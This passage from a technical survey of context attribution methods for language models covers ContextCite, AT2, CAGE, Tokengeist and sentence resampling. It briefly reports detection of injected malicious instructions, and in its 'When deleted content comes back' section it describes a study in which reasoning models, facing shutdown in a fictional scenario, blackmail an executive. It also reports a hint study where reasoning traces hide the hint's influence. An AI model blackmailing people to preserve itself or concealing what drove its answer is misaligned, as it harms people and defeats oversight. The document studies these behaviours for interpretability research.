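where $v_j$ is a list of ones and zeros marking the sentences kept in copy $j$. The penalty lets the method find more weights than it has measurements. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, because only two sentences had much effect on the answer. In theory, the number of runs needs to grow in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total.

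Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat gradients, average attention, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, it gave the highest score to the malicious instruction hidden in the document in 90 of 91 successful attacks.

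Its cost is 32 extra model runs per answer, although the analyst can reuse them to explain any statement in that answer.

Because ContextCite removes about half the document in each run, it can detect some redundancy that removing one sentence at a time would miss. Without the penalty and with enough runs, a sentence's weight would be its average effect over all combinations of the others. Two sentences that behave like the halves of the name would each get a weight of 1.0. But if five sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough to add 2.0, each matters only when the other four are missing, which is one case in 16. Each would then get a weight of 0.125, and the five weights would add up to 0.625. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to have trouble with repeated information and suggest checking its predictions on a few removals it wasn't fitted to.

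*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) treats redundancy in the opposite way. Its score credits a unit only for information that the rest of the prompt can't supply, so two exact copies of an instruction both get zero. This stops repetition from inflating the credit, but deleting every unit that scores zero would remove both copies and lose the instruction.

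Other methods look for interactions directly. SPEX adds terms for combinations of units to the surrogate model (the simple model fitted to the real one's outputs) and handles inputs of about 1,000 units. On long inputs it reproduced model outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score units separately. However, with 100 units it needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of them. ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many runs. It relies on the finding that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees can learn this pattern from fewer examples. Butler and colleagues also found that ProxySPEX kept getting more accurate as they added runs, while LASSO, which can't represent interactions, levelled off.

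A passage may also get a low score because the model already knows the fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared attribution rankings before and after fine-tuning a model on relevant documents. For four methods, including ContextCite, the overlap between the two rankings on Llama-3-8B was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the passages support the answer just as well after fine-tuning. But if the goal is to find which text changed the output, a passage that the model no longer needs should get a low score.

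### Predicting removals from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed AT2 to avoid running new ablations for every answer. Attention weights come almost free, since the model computes them anyway, but averaging them over all heads worked badly for some models. AT2 learns how much to trust each head. For a unit $s$ and an output $Y$, its score is

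$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \; \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in s} A_{\ell h}(i, j),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(i,j)$ is the attention from output token $j$ to input token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Training adjusts the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ so that the scores predict the effects of random ablations. It uses 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 model runs.

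The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of summaries and questions, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, on two more. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each answer with many ablations, even when trained on a general dataset instead of data from the task at hand. Scoring a new answer took less than half the time of one model run. After roughly 2,000 answers, AT2 uses less total compute, including training, than ContextCite at 32 runs per answer.

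AT2's score for a sentence is the sum of its scores for the tokens in it, so it cannot account for the interaction between two halves of a name. Even so, coefficients trained on single tokens worked well for sentences. Interactions inside a sentence may therefore matter less for ranking sentences than the examples above suggest, at least on these datasets.

*Tokengeist* (2026) compares words with sentences as units in multi-turn conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B. Sentences worked better for both AT2 and average attention, though the comparison used only 20 conversations. Attention often concentrates on punctuation and other tokens with little content, so a single function word can dominate a word-level ranking. Averaging over a sentence reduces the effect of these spikes.

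### Starting with sentences and refining

Sentence scores are often too coarse. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the question was how many field goals were between 20 and 30 yards. With words as units, ContextCite gave its highest score to the "26" in a sentence about a 26-yard field goal. A sentence score would have credited the whole sentence, including the player's name.

But using words throughout takes more computation and gives less reliable scores. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, word-level ContextCite predicted the effects of removals less accurately than the sentence-level version did on the other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer can depend on many words, which makes the sparse model fit less well, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. *The Query Channel* (2026)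 adds that finer units leave more combinations to explore, so a fixed number of model runs may not be enough to recover reliable scores.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a method that reduces the number of model runs. It scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and scores the mixed set again. For an article of 20 sentences with 20 words each, at ten model runs per unit, scoring every word takes 4,000 runs. MExGen takes 590 if it splits only the top sentence into words, with 200 runs for the sentences and 390 for the resulting 39 units.

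Two of MExGen's scoring algorithms are variants of standard methods that need less computation. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value using only its near neighbours. C-LIME fits a linear model like ContextCite's but changes only a few units at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these algorithms with PartitionSHAP, which groups tokens automatically and gives every token in a group the same score. They removed the highest-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured the effect on the output, where a larger effect is better.

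| Model and dataset | PartitionSHAP | One unit at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, XSum | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| DistilBart, CNN/DailyMail | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| Flan-UL2, XSum | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/DailyMail | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The advantage is large for DistilBart, a small summarisation model, and slight elsewhere. Removing one unit at a time did worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2, the largest of the three models, as one would expect if interactions matter there. All three models are old. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same sentence-then-word procedure to newer models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but splits only the top-scoring sentence into words.

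Refinement can miss relevant text because it never splits a sentence that scored low in the first round. If two sentences state the same fact and the first round removes them one at a time, both may score close to zero and never be split. Removing random subsets of sentences in the first round, as ContextCite does, makes this less likely.

It is also unclear how much readers value the extra detail. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference between sentence-level and multi-level explanations. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) finds that when a model writes its own citations, the best citation size depends on the task. Large blocks work best for summaries of long reports, and medium ones work best for questions that combine two facts.

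### How the tokenizer affects the scores

Splitting the same text into different tokens can change a model's output. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) took twenty sentences and split one token at a time into two, at all 526 places where the vocabulary allowed it. They measured how each split changed the log-probability that OLMo-2-7B assigned to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered it by 0.11 nats, 39.2% of splits raised it, and the largest drop was 4.02 nats. In the earlier example, half a name scored only 0.1 nats, so a score of that size may reflect how the text is tokenized as much as what it means.

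Language models keep most of their benchmark performance when whole prompts are split into tokens at random. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. The stronger models are less sensitive to the splitting, but attribution often compares small differences, so even a small effect could matter.

Ablating a token can unintentionally change how the tokenizer splits the remaining text. The Captum paper mentions a tokenizer that divides "spending" into `_sp` and `ending`. If an analyst deletes `_sp` from "public spending" and retokenizes the text, the tokenizer receives "publicending" and may split both words differently. Deleting whole words or editing the list of tokens directly avoids this.

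Analysts who start from token scores have to merge them into word scores, usually by taking the sum, mean or maximum. Suppose the four tokens of "northeastern" score 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the single token "rain" scores 0.6. "Northeastern" is then twice as important as "rain" by the sum (1.2 against 0.6), half as important by the mean (0.3) and slightly less important by the maximum (0.5). The mean lowers a word's score for having many tokens. The maximum uses only the highest token score, so negative scores on the other tokens have no effect.

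Summing makes the most sense when the token scores already add up to a meaningful total. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums Shapley-based scores for this reason, and *DePass* (2025) produces token scores that add up exactly to the output's logit. But no merging rule can recover an interaction between tokens that their individual scores don't reflect. The two tokens in the name each have a removal score of 0.1, so their sum is 0.2 and their mean and maximum are both 0.1, but the score for the whole name is 2.0.

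Attributions are not always worse when the tokenizer splits text heavily. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether a method's top-ranked tokens preserve a model's prediction better than random tokens do. For GPT-2, attention-based rankings beat random ones about 65% of the time in Hindi, which its tokenizer splits heavily, but only 15.8% of the time in French, which it splits much less.

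### What to put in place of removed text

ContextCite deletes sentences, which can change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a sentence about John is followed by "Charlie lives in New York" and "He sometimes visits San Francisco". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. The measured effect then reflects both the loss of a true statement about Charlie and the introduction of a false one about John.

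Deleting single words does this kind of damage more often, because most words are needed for the grammar. The model then receives text unlike its usual input, and its output may change for that reason alone. Some methods insert a mask or placeholder instead. AT2 leaves the text in place but blocks the model's attention to it. *ReAGent* (2024) replaces tokens with the predictions of a second language model, which keeps the text more natural.

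Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice between deleting and replacing tokens matters. They kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. For attention scores from a Llama-3.2 model on a test of logical inference, the ranking beat random tokens 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, most models showed the reverse pattern, probably because deleting 80% of a review leaves very little text. Most cases were less extreme, and the choice changed the overall verdict in 5 of 28. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as uncertainty.

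Natural replacements can hide a token's importance when the unit is small. If an analyst removes "horizon" from "event horizon" and asks a language model to fill the gap, the model will probably write "horizon" again, and the token will seem not to matter. Replacing the whole phrase with another of the same type, such as a different astronomical term, removes the concept while keeping the sentence natural.

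## Tracing influence through text the model has already written

Suppose again that a prompt says Anna grew up in the capital of Iceland. This time the model first writes "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik" and then gives Reykjavik as her home town. If an analyst removes "Iceland" from the prompt and rescores the home town, the score will hardly change, because the model can copy the name from its first sentence. But without "Iceland" in the prompt, the model would probably not have written that sentence. A method that scores only the prompt's direct effect on the answer misses this indirect influence. The problem grows with the amount of text a model writes before it answers, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

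### Direct and total influence

Let $x$ be the prompt, $x'$ the same prompt without one unit, and $g$ the text that the model wrote before its answer $a$. The direct influence of the unit compares the two prompts while $g$ stays the same:

$$D = \log p(a \mid x, g) - \log p(a \mid x', g).$$

Total influence lets the intermediate text change too. It compares the probability of the answer over everything the model might write first:

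$$T = \log \sum_{g} p(g \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, g) - \log \sum_{g} p(g \mid x')\, p(a \mid x', g).$$

Direct and total influence can differ greatly, as a made-up example shows. With "Iceland" in the prompt, the model writes the sentence about Reykjavik 95% of the time, and after writing it gives the right answer, "Reykjavik", 99% of the time. Without "Iceland", it writes the sentence only 2% of the time, but still gives the same answer in 98% of those cases. If the model never answers "Reykjavik" without first writing that sentence, the direct influence of "Iceland" is 0.01 nats and its total influence is 3.87 nats.

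Summing over every possible $g$ is infeasible, so some methods estimate total influence by sampling new text from the model. Others follow links through the existing text, which takes much less computation but measures something other than total influence.

### Adding up paths with CAGE

Walker and Ewetz follow links through the existing text in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method, CAGE, builds an influence graph, whose nodes are pieces of text (usually sentences) and whose links say how much an earlier piece influenced a later one. It has four steps:

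1. Score each generated unit against everything before it, using any existing attribution method.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each generated unit's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Add up the influence along every path from the prompt to the output.

If $A_{ij}$ is the share of unit $i$'s credit that goes to the earlier unit $j$, the last step is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

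The matrix $A$ holds the direct links, $A^2$ the paths through one intermediate unit, $A^3$ the paths through two, and so on. The series ends because links only run forward in the text.

Take a prompt with two sentences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a response with two, $g_1$ and $g_2$:

| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for $g_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Credit for $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

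$g_2$ depends mostly on $g_1$, which came mostly from $p_1$. Including this indirect influence, the total for $p_1$ is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$, and the total for $p_2$ is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$. Direct scores for $g_2$ alone would reverse this ranking, with 0.3 for $p_2$ and 0.1 for $p_1$.

Tracing longer chains requires higher powers of $A$. If a third sentence drew only on $g_2$, stopping at $A^2$ would give the prompt 0.4 of the credit and leave the other 0.6 on $g_1$. The paper's single-token equation, read literally, stops at $A^2$, so the matrix formula is safer to implement.

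When the output has several units, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. For $g_1$ and $g_2$ together, $p_1$ gets $0.9 + 0.64 = 1.54$. This counts $p_1$'s influence on $g_1$ twice, once for $g_1$ itself and once because $g_1$ influences $g_2$. That is a problem if the analyst wants to explain the whole passage, because $g_1$ is then part of the output.

### How well CAGE did

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on three datasets, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They combined it with five base methods and compared each result with the sum of the same method's direct prompt scores. The Math dataset consists of arithmetic word problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. In Facts, the model must list three of nine facts, and MorehopQA consists of multi-step questions about longer passages.

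On Math, coverage is the fraction of the real sentences whose share of credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The average improvement was about 87% for two base methods, ReAGent and a method that replaces one sentence at a time, and about 9% for the other three. Coverage fell slightly for Integrated Gradients on both 8-billion-parameter models (from 0.160 to 0.151 on Llama and from 0.582 to 0.580 on Qwen), and for Integrated Gradients multiplied by attention on the larger Qwen model (from 0.406 to 0.399).

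Even with CAGE, average coverage was below one half in 16 of the 20 cases. The measure also gives higher scores when credit is spread evenly, although some sentences in a word problem may matter more than others. Passing credit through intermediate sentences probably spreads it more evenly.

Deletion tests avoid this problem. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across the three datasets, typically by 11% to 16%. I find this more convincing than the coverage result, though some of the differences were tiny.

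### The assumptions behind the graph

CAGE assumes that a unit passes on influence in the same proportions as it received it. Suppose a generated sentence makes two claims, one from prompt unit $p_1$ and one from prompt unit $p_2$, and the answer uses only the second. If the nodes are sentences, $p_1$ and $p_2$ each get half the credit for the answer, but if the nodes are claims, $p_2$ gets all of it. The size of the intermediate units can therefore change the result even when the prompt units and the output stay the same. The linear formula also can't represent an answer that needs two sources together.

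Because each row adds up to 1, every generated unit passes on the same amount of credit, however little there was to explain. Raw scores of 0.009 and 0.001 become 0.9 and 0.1, just as 9 and 1 would. With tokens as nodes, the last piece of "Reykjavik" would distribute as much credit as the first. All the credit also ends up in the prompt, so none goes to facts the model learned in training.

Dropping negative scores is a problem for text that contains corrections. A wrong first attempt may lower the probability of the right answer and still lead the model to check its work. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores, if kept, would cancel positive ones and flip signs along a path. In their example without normalisation, the values grew until they hid the sentences that mattered.

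The paper's own ablations support these choices for only some base methods. With sentence replacement on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score on MorehopQA (lower is better) was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without normalisation and 0.214 with negative scores also included. With attention times Integrated Gradients, the version without normalisation did slightly better than the full one, at 0.346 against 0.351.

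CAGE may also count some influence twice. When an analyst removes $p_1$ and rescores $g_2$, the words of $g_1$ stay the same, but the model recomputes its activations at those positions without $p_1$. The "direct" score for $p_1$ therefore already includes influence that passed through the activations at $g_1$, and CAGE then adds the path through $g_1$.

### Tokengeist and provenance collapse

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal trace claims through conversations in which a model talks to a user and calls external tools. In an airline customer support example, the assistant tells the user in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". This claim rests on turn 24, where the assistant decided that the user was eligible. The assistant based that decision on the health reason the user gave in turn 23 and on an insurance record in turn 9, which it had looked up using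 the ID the user gave in turn 3.

A single pass of attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, a tool result confirming the cancellation. That turn doesn't mention insurance, so a person couldn't use it to check the refund claim. Tang and colleagues call this failure "provenance collapse". The original source gets a low score because the model had already incorporated its content into a later turn and drew on the later turn instead.

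Tokengeist works backwards from the claim. It scores the sentences of all earlier turns, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and follows up to three of those turns. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, the search stops there. If the assistant wrote it, Tokengeist runs the attribution method again on that turn. A tool result leads to the assistant turn that called the tool, through a fixed link that needs no scoring. The final graph keeps only links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest link from the same turn.

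Tokengeist returns a set of routes without measuring how much of the claim came through each. Unlike CAGE, it doesn't multiply scores along paths. After the first step it explains whole turns, so if turn 24 had also confirmed a seat change, the search could follow the source of that change too.

The test set has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in two collections of tool-using dialogues, ConFETTI and TauBench. With attention averaged over all heads as the base method, source recall (the share of original sources found) rose from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models. The table shows averages over the models. Edge F1 measures how well the links match the reference graph, penalising missing and extra links.

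| | One pass | One pass plus tool links | Full Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall, ConFETTI | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall, TauBench | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Edge F1, TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |

The fixed tool links account for over half of the improvement in edge F1 on ConFETTI, and any attribution method could add them with almost no extra computation. The links hardly affect source recall on TauBench, where the chains are longer. Recursion also helped AT2 and ContextCite. Results varied much more with AttnTrace, which averages attention over random subsets of the context, with source recall on TauBench ranging from 38% to 77%.

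Sources are harder to find when they are many turns from the claim, as well as when they are more steps back. On TauBench, one pass found 59.1% of sources that were one step back and within four turns of the claim. It found 21.0% of sources two or three steps back at the same distance, and 18.6% of sources one step back but at least ten turns away. So provenance collapse explains only some of the misses, and one pass can also miss a direct source because it is far from the claim.

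GPT-5.4 chose the claims, favouring those with a clear source, such as dates, amounts and IDs. Four GPT models then independently drew the reference graphs. The final graphs came mostly from majority votes, and people reviewed a sample of 100 and settled the 1.1% of cases where no two models agreed closely. A high score therefore means that Tokengeist's output matches a careful reading of the conversation, but not necessarily that it found what caused the model to write the claim. Plain text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, reached 76.5% source recall on TauBench when combined with the same recursion, though its edge F1 was only 14.7.

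In the main TauBench tests, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns and a smaller open model supplied the attention scores. This setup can show which earlier turns contain the information, which is often enough to check a refund claim, but it can't show what happened inside GPT-4.1. When Tang and colleagues had the open models write the turns, recursion still beat a single pass.

### Resampling sentences

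CAGE and Tokengeist both follow links through one existing text. To find out whether the model would have reached a different answer, an analyst has to let it write something else. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for reasoning traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. For each sentence $S_i$, they kept everything before it and had the model continue 100 times from that point, each time with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept $S_i$:

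$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence is kept, and $A'$ is the final answer when a new sentence replaces it. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they match. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ drops continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.

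Suppose the model gives the right answer 80% of the time with a sentence and 30% of the time without it, and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The sentence's importance is 0.58. If the percentages were swapped, it would be 0.53, so the score alone doesn't show whether the sentence helps or harms. Estimates are also noisy for a sentence that the model almost always writes. If 95 of the 100 new sentences mean the same thing as the original, only five continuations are left to compare.

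The main experiment used 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, covering ten maths problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the final answer than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits times four bits makes 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Expected accuracy had been falling but rose sharply at sentence 13, even though that sentence contains neither the answer nor any part of the calculation.

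An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This method gives the most credit to calculations and misses sentence 13, because deciding to convert the number doesn't help the model answer until it has done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured influence with the text held fixed. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The correlation between these scores and the resampling scores for the same pairs of sentences averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. But the correlation is too low for an analyst to use one method in place of the other.

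The two methods also differ greatly in how much compute they use. A trace averages 144 sentences, so resampling each sentence 100 times takes about 14,400 continuations per trace, or roughly 30 million tokens if the new text is as long as the text it replaces. Tokengeist takes about a second per claim on one GPU when it uses attention scores.

### Resampling single tokens

A change of direction can also come from a single token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues propose that a text contains a few "forking tokens", where resampling leads to very different outcomes. They replace a token with a specific alternative, let the model continue, and compare the distribution of outcomes with that for the original token. The alternative counts as a fork if the two distributions differ by more than a set threshold. They also use a statistical test for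 abrupt changes to find the points where the likely outcome shifts.

Forking analysis can give a different result from sentence resampling, which draws new sentences in proportion to how likely the model is to write them. Suppose a token has one alternative with a 1% probability, and choosing it would reverse the model's answer. Forking analysis can detect that alternative, but it may appear only once or not at all among 100 resampled sentences. Conversely, a sentence stating a plan may matter more than any token in it if every alternative wording leads to a different calculation but no single token decides which.

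| Method | Text that stays the same | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention to a sentence | all of it | change in the predictions for each later sentence |
| CAGE | all of it | share of credit that reaches each prompt unit |
| Sentence resampling | everything before the sentence | change in final answers when the model writes a different sentence |
| Forking analysis | everything before the token | change in final answers when a specific token replaces the original |

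A calculation such as $66666_{16} = 419{,}430$ shows why the first and third methods can disagree. Later sentences use the number, so blocking attention to it should affect them strongly. But if an analyst deletes the calculation and lets the model continue, the model will probably redo it and reach the same answer.

### When deleted content comes back

The same thing can happen with ideas. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs the assistant blackmails him. Before doing so, it may write that its own survival comes first, and a reader could easily take that as its motive.

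Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence repeatedly until its content stopped reappearing later in the text, and called the number of replacements the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the content never came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four replacements and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had the largest effect. The original measure, which does not account for reappearing content, had shown little difference between kinds of sentences.

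The result for plans follows partly from how it was measured, because a trace that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the reason for the missing plan. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, but it only concerns what the models wrote. Macar and colleagues point out that a model could have a self-preservation motive without stating it.

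They also compared resampled sentences with sentences inserted from elsewhere. Inserting handwritten objections to blackmail, or sentences from other traces, barely changed how often the models blackmailed the executive. When the researchers instead sampled sentences from the model at that point and chose ones with the intended meaning, the rate fell by up to 100%. The models often ignored or overwrote inserted text that didn't fit the context. A small effect from inserting a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

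### Influence that the text carries without mentioning it

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace, and let the model finish. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sharp jump at any one sentence.

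This shows that the written reasoning could lead the model to the hinted answer without the hint, but not how much of the reasoning came from the hint. Any trace that ends in B would probably push the model towards B as it gets longer, so a comparison with traces that reached B without a hint would help to isolate the hint's effect. The models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had a hint, which is some separate evidence that the hint changed the reasoning.

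Gradual influence of this kind is hard to see in a graph that keeps only the strongest links. If a hint slightly affects forty sentences, each link may fall below the threshold even though their combined effect decides the answer. CAGE adds up weak links, so it could in principle capture this effect, as long as the analyst doesn't first remove those links to make the graph easier to read.

### Segments and tokens in reasoning traces

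Resampling every sentence takes too much computation for large collections of traces. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use larger units and Integrated Gradients instead. They split each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and score every token by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. For a segment $S$ of $N$ tokens $o_1$ to $o_N$, they calculate

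$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n \mathrm{IG}(o_n)\right|}{\sum_n |\mathrm{IG}(o_n)|}.$$

If four tokens score 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the segment's strength is 0.5 and its consistency is 0.2. Early segments often have a negative total because they explore wrong ideas, but the model may need them to understand the problem. Using absolute values keeps these segments from looking unimportant. CAGE would set their negative scores to zero.

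In traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, 30% to 40% of the segments held 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues argue that removing one segment at a time would underestimate the early ones, because later text still contains their results. They chose Integrated Gradients to capture indirect influence as well. It can capture influence that passes through the activations at later positions, but like removal, it keeps the later words fixed, so it can't show that a segment caused the model to write them.

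They tested the scores by training a small model only on segments whose strength was high and whose consistency was not extreme. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 44.8% after training on full traces and 45.1% after training on random segments. When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, the advantage over full traces shrank to 0.8 points. The scores seem useful for choosing training data, but these results are only indirect evidence that the scores identify what influenced the answer.

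Token pruning works on the smallest unit, the single token. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, start with a complete reasoning trace and repeatedly delete the token whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the remaining reasoning and the answer. On school-level maths problems, equations and mathematical symbols survived longest, while pronouns and similar references were deleted early.

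A token's importance changed as its neighbours were deleted, so a ranking made from the full trace predicted later deletions less well than one updated during deletion. Removal scores for prompt tokens have the same redundancy problem. Singh and Hakkani-Tür don't regard the rankings as causal explanations of what the model computed.

Pruning favours calculations, while Bogdan and colleagues found that plans matter more. The studies used different models and problems, but both results could hold for a single trace. The sentence "let me convert this to decimal" can determine whether the model does the right calculation, but once the calculation is written, deleting the sentence hardly affects the likelihood of the answer. Pruning is therefore more useful for shortening a finished trace, and Bogdan and colleagues' method for finding where the reasoning could have gone differently.

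### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

All of these methods treat written text as the only connection between steps. In the "event horizon" example, an influence graph would link "gravity strong enough to trap light" directly to the answer. It would have no node for "black hole", because the model inferred the phrase without writing it.

Macar and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is especially likely to match the internal computation on complex problems, because the model can't do all the work in a single generation step and has to write down intermediate conclusions. But if a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, a graph of its text could be accurate for every sentence and still leave out the step that decided the answer.

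Analysts can sometimes estimate how much of an effect passes through the text. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a different ethnicity and gender. On average, the kinds of sentences in the model's reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions. The rest may have bypassed the text, or the sentence categories may have been too coarse to capture it. The 77.5% is a statistical association, and the decision could have been partly determined before the model wrote any of those sentences. To check, an analyst would have to look at the model's activations before the first sentence.

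## Finding and intervening on the positions that hold a phrase

An analyst who looks for a phrase inside a model has to choose which positions to read or change. Most studies choose the last token of the phrase, because attention only reaches backwards and the model usually can't connect "Space Needle" with Seattle before it reads the end of the name. After "Space", the text could still continue with "Jam" or "Station". This reasoning works for many words and names but less well for sentences, and even for a name the last token is often only one of several positions that matter.

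### How models assemble words from tokens

Feucht and colleagues found early evidence for the last-token rule in 2024. Using names such as "Star Wars", they tested how accurately their probes could identify nearby tokens at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name, accuracy for that token and the ones before it fell sharply within the first few layers. The last tokens of ordinary multi-token words showed the same drop, but other positions didn't. Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens while it builds a representation of the whole name.

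They also turned the effect into a score for any span of $n$ tokens that ends at position $q$:

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + W - B}{2n+1}.$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ assigns to the true token at position $t+i$. At each position in the span, Feucht and colleagues also measure this drop for the two preceding tokens. $W$ is the total for preceding tokens within the span, and $B$ is the total for those before it. For example, Llama-2-7b tokenizes "Calgary" as `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`. The fragment `g`, `ary` gets a lower score because information about `_Cal` also disappears at `g`, which suggests that the unit starts earlier.

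The score measures more than erasure. Erasure inside a three-token span can contribute at most 4/7, or 0.57, but the top sequence in one test, "lower case", has three tokens and scored 0.74. By the formula, the rest must come from tokens before the span that became easier to predict.

The score finds very little when used to list a model's vocabulary. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it returned about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the list contained less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names.

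Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested what replaces the information erased from a word's last token. They inserted that token's activation into a new prompt that asked Llama-2-7b to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of multi-token words, no layer's activation worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest the model may have no internal entry for these words. The information could also be spread over several positions, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it.

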